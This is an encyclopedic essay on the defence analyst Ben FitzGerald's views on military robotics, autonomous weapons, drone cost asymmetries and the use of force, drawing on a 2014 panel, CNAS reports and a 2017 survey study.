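# Ben FitzGerald on military robotics, autonomous weapons and human control

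## Who is Ben FitzGerald, and what is on the record?

Ben FitzGerald is an Australian defence analyst who has spent much of his career in the United States, as a consultant, think-tank researcher, Senate staff member, Pentagon official and investor. In the mid-2010s he directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and most of his public remarks on military robots date from those years. By then, armed American drones had been striking suspected militants in Pakistan and Yemen for about a decade, campaigners had started to call for a ban on "killer robots", and the Pentagon had issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. FitzGerald joined the debate from the side of those who advise the US military, but he was never one of the main writers on the subject. The record of his views consists of one long panel discussion from February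 2014, a handful of press quotations, and some reports he co-wrote.

### Career

FitzGerald began his career at the technology companies Unisys, Rational Software and IBM. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ben FitzGerald*, a biographical note from his CNAS years, he helped government clients there, including defence and signals-intelligence agencies, fit their technology to their aims. He then moved from Australia to set up the North American business of Noetic, an Australian-owned strategy consultancy, and ran it as managing director. He was doing this by 2007, when his work there won the first of three export awards from the Australian Capital Territory. Noetic's American clients included the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Marine Corps, and FitzGerald designed and led war games for military and civilian audiences.

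FitzGerald was still at Noetic on 12 June 2013, when he spoke on a panel about emerging technologies and their ethics at the CNAS annual conference. CNAS (2013) listed another panellist, Irving Lachow, as director of its technology programme. By February 2014 FitzGerald had that job.

He then worked as a professional staff member for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and after that as executive director for strategy, data and design in the Pentagon office that handles acquisition, the buying of weapons and equipment. There he led the reorganisation of the old acquisition, technology and logistics office. His CNAS biography, *Ben FitzGerald*, calls this the largest such change since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reshaped the American military command. His published biographies do not date either post, but the two must fit into roughly two years. He was still writing with CNAS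 colleagues around the time James Mattis became defence secretary in January 2017, and he had left both posts by 7 March 2019, when Stevens (2019), in *Ben FitzGerald Joins CNAS Defense Program as Adjunct Senior Fellow*, announced his return to the think tank.

The 2019 appointment was part-time, and CNAS now lists him as a former adjunct. His main job by then was at Lupa, a private investment firm where he became a partner and took charge of investments in technology "with broadly defined security implications".

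One of the companies he backed in 2019 was Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. He became its executive chair in May 2023, and Rebellion Defense (2023) then announced that he would take over as chief executive on 1 January 2024. He still held that post in April 2025. As chief executive, he has appeared mostly in coverage of the company's navy contracts, including an interview for Defense One's *The Navy is building dashboards for its connect-everything effort* (2024) and quotations in Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025). These comments should be read differently from his work in 2014, when he was a think-tank analyst with no product to sell, because he is now describing his own company's product.

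### Drones, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

A drone is an aircraft without a crew on board. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Some drones are autonomous weapons, but in most armed use so far a person flies the drone remotely and decides when to fire, as with the Predator, the aircraft that made American drone strikes famous. The difference in hardware can be small. The Switchblade is a small American flying munition that its manufacturer sells as semiautonomous. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, believed the technology to make it fully autonomous was already within reach.

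Military writers describe the human part in an attack by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. Colonel Patrick Mahaney, a US Army special forces officer, gave an example in the Carnegie Council's *The Future of American Warfighting* (2014), the transcript of the panel on which he sat with FitzGerald. He described a miniature armed drone that a soldier flies to the target and can wave off at the last moment, for instance if a child runs out.
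- With a human on the loop, the weapon does not wait for approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis system has a mode like this for defending ships: it fires on incoming missiles that fit preset criteria unless the crew intervenes.
- With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Fortune reported in February 2023 that fully autonomous drones were already defending Ukrainian energy facilities against other drones, and it used "fully autonomous" for weapons that need no human supervision.

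On this usage, an autonomous weapon can have a person on the loop or out of it. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Enemark observes that problems of terminology have often frustrated the talks. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the same inquiry, Watts points out that systems able to select and engage targets with limited human intervention are already widely used around the world.

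In 2014, FitzGerald told the panel that the aircraft then in the news were "not actually killer robots" because people piloted them remotely. He thought that discussing the technology before it reached the battlefield would be rare and good. He was right about the Predator. But if ship defences like Aegis count as autonomous weapons, some had already been on the battlefield for decades, and his point about timing applies only to more mobile and wider-ranging machines.

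### The NeXTech war games

FitzGerald's first documented work on military robots was NeXTech, a series of workshops and war games that Noetic ran for the Pentagon's Rapid Reaction Technology Office. The aim was to find technologies that might change warfare by about 2025. Peter Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, led the sessions. He wrote *Wired for War*, a widely read book on military robotics.

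The first took place in Washington in June 2012. Live Science's *US Military Brainstorms Future Game-Changers* reports that the scientists, officers and business people there looked at robots, 3D printing, energy, human enhancement and software. They could not agree on what makes a technology a "game-changer", or whether the term fit expensive stealth bombers or cheap roadside bombs. At the second session, at the Army War College in Pennsylvania that August, only one futuristic technology tended to stand out, according to Live Science's *Future Battlefields*: swarms of tiny robots that could spy, or clear enemy-held buildings without risking soldiers' lives. Singer compared the Predator and the ground robots of the day to the Model T Ford, as first-generation machines.

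The fourth game, at Annapolis on 27 and 28 March 2013, dealt with law, ethics and policy. The Rapid Reaction Technology Office and the US Naval Academy sponsored it, Noetic hosted it and Singer directed it, as Nextgov's *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms* (2013) records. The fullest list of what went on comes from a student who was an intern at Noetic and wrote it up for a university newspaper, the Daily Nexus. Military officers, philosophers, lawyers and industry experts took part. They worked through four scenarios:

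- a naval blockade over disputed islands;
- a conventional assault by a brigade to drive an invading force out of an allied state;
- a rogue state trying to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- a coordinated terrorist attack in a city during a high-profile event.

Nextgov's article describes one such discussion. In the scenario, a rogue state appears ready to use biological weapons, and the United States has secretly developed a "counter-virus" that could infect and destroy the stockpile. A lawyer would say that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids using the counter-virus, and perhaps that developing it already broke the treaty. An ethicist might answer that it resembles a vaccination and that the alternatives look worse, since a cyberattack could disable the containment systems and firebombs would kill people. A policy adviser would worry about the precedent, or might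 prefer a much heavier strike as a warning to others.

According to the intern, two concerns came up in every scenario, and nearly all the participants shared them, from pacifist philosophers to infantry officers. One was that some of the new weapons would require forces to target civilians. A microwave "pain ray" might spare lives by incapacitating fighters who hide in a crowd, but the operator would have to aim it at the crowd. The other was how to signal an escalation of force with such weapons, since a warning works only if the other side understands it. Participants also debated whether machines operated from the far side of the world would take over reconnaissance and targeted strikes, and what would happen to armed forces and societies once those machines worked better without a human operator.

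The Lowy Institute note says FitzGerald "led NeXTech", while Live Science and Nextgov give the leading role to Singer. These accounts are compatible, since FitzGerald ran the firm that held the contract and hosted the events, and Singer directed the sessions. In 2014 FitzGerald told a Carnegie Council audience only that he had done a Pentagon project on game-changing technology "with Peter Singer". None of the published accounts of the Annapolis game quotes him or describes anything he did there, so the worries about civilians and escalation should be attributed to the participants. He surely knew of these worries, and in 2014 he raised a real case of a drone near disputed islands, but that is weak evidence that he shared them. The only NeXTech result he reported himself is that a new technology helps the weaker side more than the stronger.

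### Who wrote *20YY*

FitzGerald was new to his post at CNAS when it published *20YY* in January 2014, but he did not write the report. In it, Work and Brimley (2014) forecast a new kind of warfare in which uncrewed and autonomous systems play the central roles. Robert Work was then the think tank's chief executive and Shawn Brimley its director of studies. They thanked FitzGerald and others, including the political scientist Michael Horowitz, for "critical insights" during the drafting. They singled out Paul Scharre, a new colleague who was to lead the follow-up work. They took sole responsibility for the analysis and noted that CNAS holds no institutional positions.

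FitzGerald read drafts of *20YY*, and some of the report's ideas appear in his panel remarks a month after its publication. Work and Brimley expected "operational necessity" and the rising cost of people and crewed platforms to drive the United States towards autonomous systems. FitzGerald predicted that "an operational need" would tip the balance. All three rejected the hope of the 1990s that sensors and networks would lift the fog of war. FitzGerald may have given Work and Brimley these ideas or taken them from the report, or the ideas may have been common where they worked. The panel transcript is good evidence that he held them in February 2014, but it does not make him responsible for the rest of *20YY*, such as its forecast that increasingly autonomous systems would soon replace remotely piloted ones.

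### What he said himself

| Date | Statement | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Game Changers*, a CNAS report on disruptive technology | Joint work with CNAS colleagues |
| February 2014 | Carnegie Council panel | His own speech, transcribed |
| 2016 | Remarks on autonomy to NPR, the US public radio network | Press quotation |
| 2017 | *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* | Joint work with Horowitz and Scharre |
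| February 2024 | Defense One interview | His own words, edited and condensed |
| April 2025 | Defense One article on target-spotting software | Press quotations |

The 2014 panel is the most important source in the table because it is the only place where he talks at length and unprompted about drones, autonomy, cost and ethics together. He also takes questions from the audience. However, several of the panel's most quotable ideas came from the other two speakers. Noah Shachtman, a journalist, imagined insurgents with their own drones beating American troops in 2023. Mahaney described the drone that can be waved off and recommended using swarms of cheap drones to attack expensive ones, although FitzGerald had earlier made a related point about swarms and fighter jets. FitzGerald said "I totally agree" to Mahaney's account of the small armed drone, which is some evidence of his view, but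 weaker than an argument of his own. He also told the audience that he had no security clearances, so he was guessing as an outsider when he said that crewed jets had carried out some of the strikes in Yemen.

His other publications add little on robots. The reports that CNAS and the Lowy Institute list under his name deal mainly with the defence industry, procurement, cyber command and 3D printing. The drone study with Horowitz and Scharre is the exception among the later ones. After his return in 2019, he co-wrote *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, about technology cooperation among allies.

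FitzGerald has made no known statement since 2019 on whether weapons should be allowed to choose their own targets, and no known public remark on military AI after April 2025. His few comments between those dates concern software that sits between sensors and people. In the 2024 interview, he discussed a small contract, worth about $223,000, for tools to help sailors judge whether their command systems were working for them. He said he wanted to "help the humans in those systems understand if they're being effective". In a company press release from the same month, he said only in general terms that "secure and trusted human-machine teaming" is critical.

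The 2025 quotations are more specific. Rebellion's Iris software filters a warship's sensor data, predicts how objects will move and helps sailors assign weapons to targets. The navy planned to test it on two ships in 2026. FitzGerald explained it with two examples of anomalies: a slow object much smaller than a passenger jet that identifies itself as an airliner, and an "oil tanker" travelling faster than any tanker ever has. "Humans should be looking at that," he said, because busy crews miss such anomalies. As he described it, Iris directs human attention and does not fire weapons. But the company was fitting it to Aegis, which can fire without waiting for approval, and he did not discuss how Iris would work with Aegis in that mode.

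Rebellion also publishes AI principles, which include the line "humans should have ultimate control of our technology". The statement is undated and unsigned, and FitzGerald may not have helped write it.

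## What advantages and dangers did he see in robotic weapons?

FitzGerald's main argument about robotic weapons was that cheap drones can threaten very expensive things. This favors whoever has the drones over whoever owns the expensive things, and in 2014 the United States owned a great many of them. He saw advantages for the American military only if it changed how it bought weapons, and he doubted it would do so before a crisis.

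### One F-22 against 200 drones

On the Carnegie Council panel, FitzGerald used the example of the F-22, which he called the most capable air-to-air fighter in the world. He priced it at $187 million and asked what would happen if an enemy sent up 200 "dumb" drones at $1,000 each. The drones would cost $200,000 in total, so the fighter costs 935 times as much. A gap between what an attacker spends on a weapon and what the defender loses or spends to stop it is called a cost asymmetry.

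The price may be a slip of the tongue. Martin and FitzGerald put the F-22 fleet at roughly 187 aircraft in *The future of the military is robots building robots*. Estimates of the aircraft's cost differ widely depending on whether they include development. The argument holds even if the price is wrong, because at $100 million the fighter would still cost 500 times as much as the drones.

Even if the attacker loses all 200 drones every time, it comes out ahead financially as long as more than one attempt in 935 destroys a fighter. But the drones might not manage even that against an F-22 in flight, which can fly faster than sound and above 15,000 metres. A $1,000 drone is roughly a hobbyist's quadcopter, which flies low and at about the speed of a car until its battery runs out, so the pilot could simply fly away. The drones also could not herd the fighter into a trap, because "dumb" drones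 do not coordinate and so, strictly speaking, are not a swarm.

The example works better if the F-22 has to stop the drones rather than escape them. It carries eight air-to-air missiles in its internal bays, so most of the 200 drones would get past, and each missile costs hundreds of times as much as the drone it hits. American forces faced a version of this problem in the Middle East from October 2023. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2025) describes attacks by Iranian-backed militias on bases in Iraq and Syria, often with only one or two drones. US troops shot most of them down, but the attacks kept coming, injured soldiers and ran down the stock of interceptors. In June 2025 the United States gave its own forces a shipment of anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine.

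### Aircraft on the ground

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks near the runways. It reportedly launched 117 of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike* (2025). The main targets were long-range bombers of the kind Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. Footage that Janes (2025) examined shows one drone flying underneath a cruise missile on a bomber's wing.

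Ukrainian officials said they had destroyed 41 bombers, as CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) reported. Outside analysts found far fewer:

- OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), from a Polish research institute, confirmed 12 bombers destroyed or damaged, nearly 10% of the strike potential of Russia's strategic aviation, plus one transport plane.
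- The broadcaster RFE/RL confirmed at least 11 destroyed bombers, according to Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).
- The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* put the likely loss at about a dozen aircraft.
- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* has the highest figures, with 15 destroyed aircraft on satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage.

If a dozen is right, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it hit, where FitzGerald had imagined 200 for one.

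The financial loss is harder to estimate. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* values the destroyed bombers at more than $7 billion. That seems to match Ukraine's own count of 41 aircraft, at about $170 million each. A dozen at the same price would be worth about $2 billion. Even if each of the 117 drones cost $100,000, far more than small attack drones usually do, the total would be under $12 million, and a $2 billion loss would still be about 170 times as large. This comparison leaves out the trucks, the agents and the long planning. It also leaves out that Russia cannot replace the bombers, because it no longer builds either type.

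FitzGerald's calculation holds much better for aircraft on the runway than for aircraft in the air, provided somebody can get the drones close enough. The attack is less informative about autonomous weapons. OSW reports that the drones took off autonomously and had AI-based guidance, but Janes calls them FPV drones, which a pilot normally steers through a camera.

### What he wanted the United States to build

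FitzGerald told the panel that he had written about this cost problem at CNAS, but he gave no title. The best match is *Process Over Platforms*, published two months earlier, in which Martin and FitzGerald (2013) proposed using 3D printing and robotic assembly to build uncrewed combat aircraft quickly and cheaply. In their article on robots building robots, they made the same case and explained why losing one F-22 would matter so much. The F-22 took 22 years to develop, while the F-4, a fighter from the late 1950s, took about six and cost nearly 95% less in constant dollars. In one study, the research organisation RAND expected the F-22 to shoot down 27 enemy aircraft for each one lost. But production had ended and the fleet was small, so an enemy who destroyed a single F-22 could claim a strategic victory without winning the war.

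Aaron Martin and FitzGerald proposed aircraft that would last five or seven years instead of forty or more. The air force would try many models, build large numbers of the best ones in a crisis, and leave rivals guessing about what came next. They called this "an inherently cost-imposing strategy" because rivals would have to spend heavily to keep up, which would give the United States the cost advantage. The article describes full combat aircraft, some able to fly alongside F-22s, rather than swarms of $1,000 drones. Martin was a strategic planner at Northrop Grumman, the defence contractor that built the experimental X-47B combat drone, so his employer stood to gain from such a programme.

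In *Process Over Platforms* (2013), a short summary published by the think tank CNAS, FitzGerald wrote that how the military builds its weapons would probably matter more than which weapons it builds. Most of his later work at CNAS followed from this idea. FitzGerald and Sayler (2014) described a "growing disconnect" between what the Pentagon needed and what its way of doing business could deliver. CNAS (2016) introduced Future Foundry, a project to find better ways for the Pentagon to work with several industries.

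### *Game Changers*

*Game Changers* (FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley, 2013), his first CNAS report, had warned more broadly a few months before the panel that the United States could not assume its technological lead would last. It drew on the findings of the NeXTech war games and covered five technologies: autonomous systems, 3D printing, directed energy such as lasers, cyber weapons, and drugs or devices that improve human performance.

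They went further on autonomy than FitzGerald did on the panel. In a passage that Estes (2013) quotes in *In the Future, Wars Will Be Fought with Lasers and Robots*, they wrote that militaries might need "fully autonomous ISR or even combat missions" to get the full benefit of drones (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). They called such uses contentious and did not say that the United States should adopt them. They also expected ground robots to take over basic tasks because soldiers were expensive and battlefields were becoming deadlier.

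The recommendations were much tamer. They called for Congress to require annual reports on defence research, for the Pentagon to set up a standing task force on next-generation technology, and for several years of war games on how new technology might change military competition. None of them is specifically about autonomous weapons.

Two weeks later the same three authors returned to swarms in CNAS's *The End of the U.S. Military's Tech Edge?* (2013). They argued that precision weapons had made numbers less important, but that numbers could matter again once both sides had long-range, precise and stealthy weapons. They also suggested that lasers, which can fire repeatedly, might cancel the advantage of an attacker with many cheap drones. Twelve years later, that defence was still mostly unrealised. Pettyjohn and Campbell thought high-power microwaves were the best defence against swarms,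 and they were still urging the Pentagon to turn such weapons from promising projects into regular purchases.

*Game Changers* argued that a technology changes war only when it comes with a concept for using it and a problem to solve, in a culture willing to accept it. One of its examples was Germany's blitzkrieg, which used tanks, aircraft and radios that Germany's enemies also had. Krajewski, who reviewed the report with Cheney Peters for a naval-affairs website, fairly asked why it then put so much stress on the technology. By February 2014 FitzGerald sounded closer to Krajewski's view, complaining to the panel that the military paid for the special effects and neglected the script.

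### Why a new weapon might help the weaker side

FitzGerald said that NeXTech had found "significant additional marginal utility for the weaker actor" in game-changing technology. Marginal utility is the benefit of having one more of something. The United States already has jets, satellites and cruise missiles, so a new drone lets it do only a little more than before. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has no air force, so a similar drone lets it watch and strike from the air, which it otherwise could not do.

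This is convincing up to a point, but the side that gains more can still lose. FitzGerald gave the example of an armoured vehicle that fighters in Libya or Syria had built with no windows, cameras on the outside and a games controller inside. It was a big improvement for them, but he admitted that it would do badly against an American tank. He did not expect any state to match the whole American arsenal, but he did expect the United States to lose "in one specific area", perhaps in a city or to a particular kind of strike.

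Cheney Peters pointed out that some technology also stays out of reach because it needs rare materials or long training, with nuclear weapons the obvious example. Cheap drones need neither, and the attacks on American bases since 2023 fit FitzGerald's argument well.

The war in Ukraine only partly fits FitzGerald's argument. Ukraine is the weaker side and has used drones to hit targets it could hardly have reached otherwise. But Russia also uses them in large numbers, and when both sides do, the side that can build more has an advantage. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap precision weapons to accelerate. Strong states are also a reason to adopt robotics. General David Berger, a former head of the US Marine Corps, took it up partly because he thought China would outbuild the United States, as he explained in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond*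 (2025). FitzGerald's argument therefore seems strongest for the first few drones a group acquires, and weaker for a long war that uses millions of them.

### Isolated states

The panel's last question was about deterrence. FitzGerald said new manufacturing methods might let a country make advanced weapons at scale without a large population or workforce. He worried less about China than about states like North Korea, or the Myanmar of ten years earlier, because China belongs to the international system, has plenty to lose from a war, and can be pressured by other countries in many ways. An isolated state with a big drone fleet and a serious cyber force would be harder to deter. "We have fewer of them," he said of the ways to pressure such a state. He thought existing diplomacy would be enough for the time being, but he expected future "rogue actors" to be more dangerous in ways that the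 tools for handling nuclear threats would not cover.

Colonel Mahaney, the special forces officer on the panel, said more bluntly that the real deterrent is that the United States can find you and kill you. But he was unsure how well this works against non-state groups.

Iran and its allies offer the closest test of FitzGerald's predictions. Iran has been under heavy sanctions for years, and Pettyjohn and Campbell trace the spread of its drones to armed groups back to 2004. One of those groups, the Houthis of Yemen, fought American ships in the Red Sea from late 2023 until May 2025. Economic pressure had little effect on them. Bombing may have worked in the end, since they agreed to a truce with the United States after weeks of heavy strikes, but it took a long time. FitzGerald was therefore right that economic and military pressure would be weak, but so far he has been wrong about how such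 groups would get their weapons. The Houthis did not need an automated factory because they had the backing of Iran, a country of about 90 million people with its own arms industry.

### How his forecasts fared

FitzGerald thought that private companies and foreign governments were investing so much that autonomous systems were "a done deal" and the only question was when. He gave no date, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. In a survey CNAS (2014) published a month later, more than half of the respondents expected major militaries to fully integrate unmanned systems within ten years and autonomous ones within twenty. The twenty-year mark is still years away. Partial autonomy has advanced quickly in Ukraine, but people still play a critical part in decisions to attack, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.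 FitzGerald was right about what would drive development. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends* credits much of the progress to small, efficient processors that phone companies had paid to develop.

Budget cuts were then hitting the Pentagon's drone and autonomous programmes harder than others, and FitzGerald expected the armed services to treat autonomy as "something of a hobby horse" until an operational need changed that. Such a need might arise if the air force failed to control the sky somewhere, if other countries started using autonomous systems in large numbers, or if the military had no other tool for the job. CNAS's *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014) made a similar complaint that summer and blamed the Pentagon's "entrenched bureaucracies" more than its budget.

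The Pentagon announced Replicator nine years later, in August 2023. It planned to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The war in Ukraine was a large part of the reason. T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase, told the Brookings audience how frustrating it was to see the Ukrainian battlefield saturated with drones when American units had so few. One army brigade commander had found no modern drones in his unit when he took over.

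When Allen left in mid-2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. He counted that as a success, though as a former director he had reason to, and he said that land forces probably needed ten times as many. Little had changed outside the programme. The Defense Innovation Board's *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2024) found that many Pentagon organisations were experimenting with small numbers of these weapons, but it found no clear sign of what the department wanted to buy in bulk.

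Larger orders followed. The Pentagon committed more than $1 billion to get 340,000 small drones by 2027, and the army aimed for at least a million by 2028. By 2026 manufacturers had produced about 30,000 under the Pentagon's plan, less than a tenth of the total. American industry still can't make small drones on that scale, and CNAS (2026) calls for "a fundamentally different approach to manufacturing", roughly what Martin and FitzGerald asked for in 2013.

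FitzGerald was right, then, that the Pentagon would wait for a need, but the need was first for cheap drones, most of which people still fly. The need for autonomy came largely from jamming. A drone that depends on a pilot is useless once the enemy cuts the radio link, so manufacturers began to build drones that can complete a mission alone. On the panel, Mahaney had named the radio link as the drone's weak point. FitzGerald added that future enemies would keep modifying their drones to get round American defences, as insurgents had done with roadside bombs, and that they would adapt in months while the Pentagon planned in decades. Allen's account of the friendly side supports this. Ukrainians updated their drone software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years.

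His forecast about cities has been less accurate. He said the United States would "spend a lot of money on big systems", not use them, and end up in ugly urban fighting. In September 2014, seven months later, the F-22 flew its first combat mission, over Syria. American destroyers spent much of 2024 shooting down drones and missiles in the Red Sea. Iraqi and Syrian forces did most of the terrible ground fighting in Mosul and Raqqa, with support from American advisers and air power. The United States has not fought in Ukraine's city battles. Weapons can also be useful without being used, and FitzGerald agreed when Shachtman, the journalist on the panel, suggested that the big systems were there to deter a world war.

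His prediction that war would become more confusing has held up better. He said armies would have more sensors than ever, but war would still become "more lethal, more confusing, more complex". Drones now watch much of the front in Ukraine, which makes it dangerous to gather troops in one place, but they have not made the battlefield clear to the people on it. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. In the June 2025 attack, Russia failed to notice the trucks beside its own air bases. Analysts later had satellite pictures and the drones' video, but still could not agree on how many aircraft Russia had lost.

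## Did he think drones make it easier to use force?

FitzGerald thought drones probably do make it easier to use force, but he said so only once, near the end of the February 2014 panel, after listing reasons to expect the opposite. Earlier that evening, he had argued that people who objected to drones were really objecting to a policy. The study he published three years later with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre is relevant to both remarks.

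### Libya and the policy behind the strikes

In his opening remarks at the Carnegie Council, FitzGerald said drones were contentious because the United States used them against irregular fighters, often outside war zones, where civilians might also die. "It's not actually an issue of the UAV," he said, using the military abbreviation for a drone. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, American drones had mostly hit tanks and other clearly identified enemy targets, which he called "not contentious at all". He suspected that crewed jets had flown some of the most controversial strikes in Yemen. If people object to the strikes in Yemen whichever aircraft carries them out, but don't mind a drone hitting a tank, then they aren't objecting to the drone itself.

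Libya is a weaker example than it sounds. FitzGerald asked who in the room knew what the drones had done there, and few hands went up, so perhaps nobody protested because hardly anybody knew. The campaign was also contentious in Washington because the Obama administration told Congress in June 2011 that it could continue without authorisation, partly because American forces faced so little risk of casualties. That argument covered crewed jets too, but it applies most strongly to drones.

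His general point has more support. Four months after the panel, the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) also said the heated debate was about lethal strikes away from traditional battlefields. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a survey experiment in which about 52% of people supported drone strikes. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when the questions raised doubts about who the targets were and whether civilians would suffer. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), which draws on a survey from March 2021, argues that the public's view can also depend on whether strikes serve tactical or strategic ends, and on whether one country or several set the limits on them. All this suggests that policy matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is irrelevant. Showing that would take a comparison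 between a drone and a jet making the same strike.

### Would cheaper wars mean more wars?

An audience member pointed out that the risk of losing money, lives and reputation had always held countries back from war, and asked what would restrain them once weapons became cheaper and more precise. FitzGerald gave some reasons why new technology might discourage intervention, but conceded that "taking dollars and human lives out of the calculation" creates incentives "to probably undertake more conflicts". He said the answer would have to come from better strategy.

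This is compatible with what he said about Libya. People can object to the killing of a suspect in Yemen whatever aircraft is used, and a president can still order such killings more often when no pilot could be killed or imprisoned. But FitzGerald went too far when he said the drone wasn't the issue. If the United States would have made far fewer of these strikes with crewed jets, the drone is part of the reason the policy exists. Micah Zenko and Sarah Kreps made a similar argument in June 2014. CFR's *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* summarises their case that drones lower the threshold for military action because no pilot can be lost, and that they are less responsive to warnings that might otherwise defuse a clash.

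FitzGerald took his main counterargument from "Tom Mankin" (the transcript's spelling), almost certainly the strategist Thomas Mahnken. Mahnken argued that for 20 or 30 years the United States had been able to send its forces to fight far from home at little strategic risk, whatever the cost in dollars. The spread of missiles and other weapons that keep ships and aircraft at a distance was now raising that risk. FitzGerald added that if everyone had the same technology, no side would dominate, and this rough parity would itself be a barrier to intervention. He also doubted that the United States could afford to use "boutique, expensive" weapons against cheap ones, which is the reasoning behind his F-22 example.

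The argument works for large interventions but much less well for drones. Strong air defences make it dangerous to send a crewed jet, which gives a commander more reason to use a drone to watch or hit a target. And the militants American drones were striking in 2014 had almost no air defences.

Colonel Mahaney thought the questioner had focused on the wrong constraint. He said war was still expensive for the United States, but the true limit was political legitimacy, people saying "This ain't right". Now that anyone with a phone can report on anything, people make that judgment quickly, and the misconduct of a single American soldier can do great damage. He accepted that some states and armed groups "wouldn't care less". FitzGerald had made a similar point earlier, calling American values a strategic advantage as well as the right thing to hold on to.

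The survey that Good Authority describes partly backs up Mahaney's view, since support fell by nearly half once people had to think about civilians. It also suggests how the restraint can fail, because legitimacy limits a government only if the public hears about the victims. Even at FitzGerald's evening event about drones, most of the audience didn't know what drones had done in Libya.

### The drone near the Senkaku Islands

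FitzGerald's most specific worry was about a crisis between states. Japan controls the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea, and China claims them as the Diaoyu. A few months before the panel, he said, China had flown a drone directly towards the islands to send a message. Two Japanese F-15s escorted it away without firing. Japan "immediately" announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its airspace, and China answered that this would be an act of war, the same as shooting down a crewed aircraft. He thought China had bought drones partly because everyone else was, and hadn't thought through how to control them or what the international norms should be.

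His account slightly oversimplified events. Gettinger writes in *An Act of War* that the flight took place on 9 September 2013 and that the drone entered Japanese airspace. FitzGerald said it did not, and he was probably right. Astro Awani's *Japan's PM warns China on use of force as jets scrambled* places it in Japan's air defence identification zone, a much wider area in which a country expects approaching aircraft to identify themselves. But Japan's response wasn't immediate. Its plan became known only in October and covered only drones that ignored warnings to leave.

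China's defence ministry replied on 26 October. Xinhua's *Chinese drone training in line with international law, practice* (2013) reports that the ministry's spokesman called shooting down a drone "a severe provocation to China and an act of war". Capital FM's *China coastguard keeps heat on Japan in island row* has a slightly softer translation, "an act of war of sorts". He doesn't compare drones with crewed aircraft in either report, so the comparison may be FitzGerald's interpretation. On 28 October, four Chinese coastguard ships spent about two hours in the waters around the islands.

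Lawyers disagreed about the rules for shooting down drones. In Opinio Juris' *Does Japan's Pledge to Shoot Down Chinese Drones Violate International Law?* (2013), Julian Ku wrote that Japan and China could both follow the law in good faith and still end up fighting, because each believes the airspace is its own. He thought Japan might appeal to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which bans pilotless flights over another member's territory. Raul Pedrozo replied that the treaty doesn't apply to military and other state aircraft. Ku also doubted that downing a drone could matter as much as downing a crewed plane. Ian Henderson argued that a state's drone is comparable to a warship, and that an attack on a warship counts as an armed attack even if the whole crew is ashore. On that view, China could have claimed a right of self-defence if Japan had shot down one of its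 drones.

"We probably shouldn't be figuring this stuff out on the precipice of a conflict," FitzGerald told the panel, but he expected governments to do so, and so far they have. Japan's Joint Staff reported in *中国軍機の動向について* (2026) that a Chinese drone flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni and back on 3 December 2026, and that Japan scrambled fighters, as it had in 2013. Three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November 2026. Eleven days later, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the allies still disagreed about whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026).

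### The experiment with Horowitz and Scharre

In their report *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, published on 7 March 2017, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald gave survey respondents a scenario that looks a lot like the Senkaku episode. FitzGerald's name comes last, and nothing in the report shows which parts he wrote.

They surveyed three groups in 2016:

- 259 Americans, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay;
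- 263 Indians, recruited in the same way;
- 656 "experts", whom CNAS found by email, on the web and through social media. Nearly half had some military service, 46% had worked with drones, and 102 came from outside the United States.

Everyone read about a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. A random half of each group read about drones and the other half about crewed military aircraft, with the wording otherwise the same. They then answered three questions. Would you approve of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, given a 50% chance that the other side shoots it down? Would you approve of shooting down the other side's aircraft there? If the other side had shot down one of yours, would you approve of shooting down its next military plane, crewed or not? The last question measures support for escalation, a step by one side in a crisis that makes the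 conflict wider or more violent.

The report gives exact figures only for the American public. That week AFCEA, an association for military electronics and communications, published a news item, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, which gave different figures without saying which group they described.

| Share who approved | Report, US public: drone | Report, US public: crewed | AFCEA: drone | AFCEA: crewed |
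|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft | 52% | about 42% | 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
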